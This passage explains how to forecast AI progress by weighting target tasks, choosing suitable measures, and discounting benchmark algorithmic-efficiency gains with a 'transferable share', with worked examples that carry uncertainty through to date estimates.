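A forecaster should begin by specifying the tasks the forecast covers and the weight of each. "Advanced AI" is too vague, because a gain in programming may be almost all that matters for a forecast of AI research but matter very little for one about nursing. One way to set the weights is by pay, as Davidson does.

The next step is to choose a measure as close to those tasks as possible. The measured quantity also has to match the forecast. Training compute suits forecasts of when someone can build a system, and the price of use suits forecasts of when customers can afford it. Tests of real work, such as the Remote Labor Index, are closer to most economic targets than GPQA Diamond but can't yet supply an efficiency rate. For now, a forecaster may have to combine a benchmark rate with an estimate of how much of the measured gain carries over to real work.

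That estimate can be written as a transferable share:

transferable share = ln(gain on the target tasks) ÷ ln(gain on the benchmark)

Suppose newer models need 30 times less compute to reach an old score on the benchmark, but only 8 times less on a sample of held-out tasks like those in the forecast. The share of the benchmark gain that carries over, on a log scale, is ln 8 ÷ ln 30, or about 0.61. Raising a yearly benchmark gain to the power of 0.61 gives the estimated gain on the target tasks, so a tenfold gain becomes about fourfold. Cotra's discount corresponds to a share of 16 ÷ 30, or 0.53. The share can exceed 1 if general methods help the target tasks more than they help the benchmark. If the starting rate already includes a discount, as Ho's may, applying the full share would count part of the discount twice.

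Without data from held-out tasks, giving a range is more honest than giving a single value. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, criticized Cotra's model for treating inputs such as algorithmic efficiency as fixed values instead of distributions, which he thought made the forecast overconfident. Alexander notes that the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median forecast.

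A forecaster should also carry the uncertainty in both inputs through to the adjusted rate. Suppose the undiscounted benchmark rate is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and the transferable share is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.4 to 1 (an invented range). If the logarithm of the rate is normally distributed and the two inputs are independent, the median rate on the target tasks is about 4.6-fold a year, with an 80% interval from about 1.6 to 19.

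A forecaster can then convert these rates into dates. If physical training compute grows 3.6-fold a year, as in Epoch AI's figures, a millionfold increase in effective compute takes 3.9 years at the undiscounted tenfold rate of algorithmic progress. With the adjusted distribution, the median is 4.9 years and the 80% interval runs from about 3.3 to 8 years. The discount delays the median by one year, which is small compared with the width of the interval.
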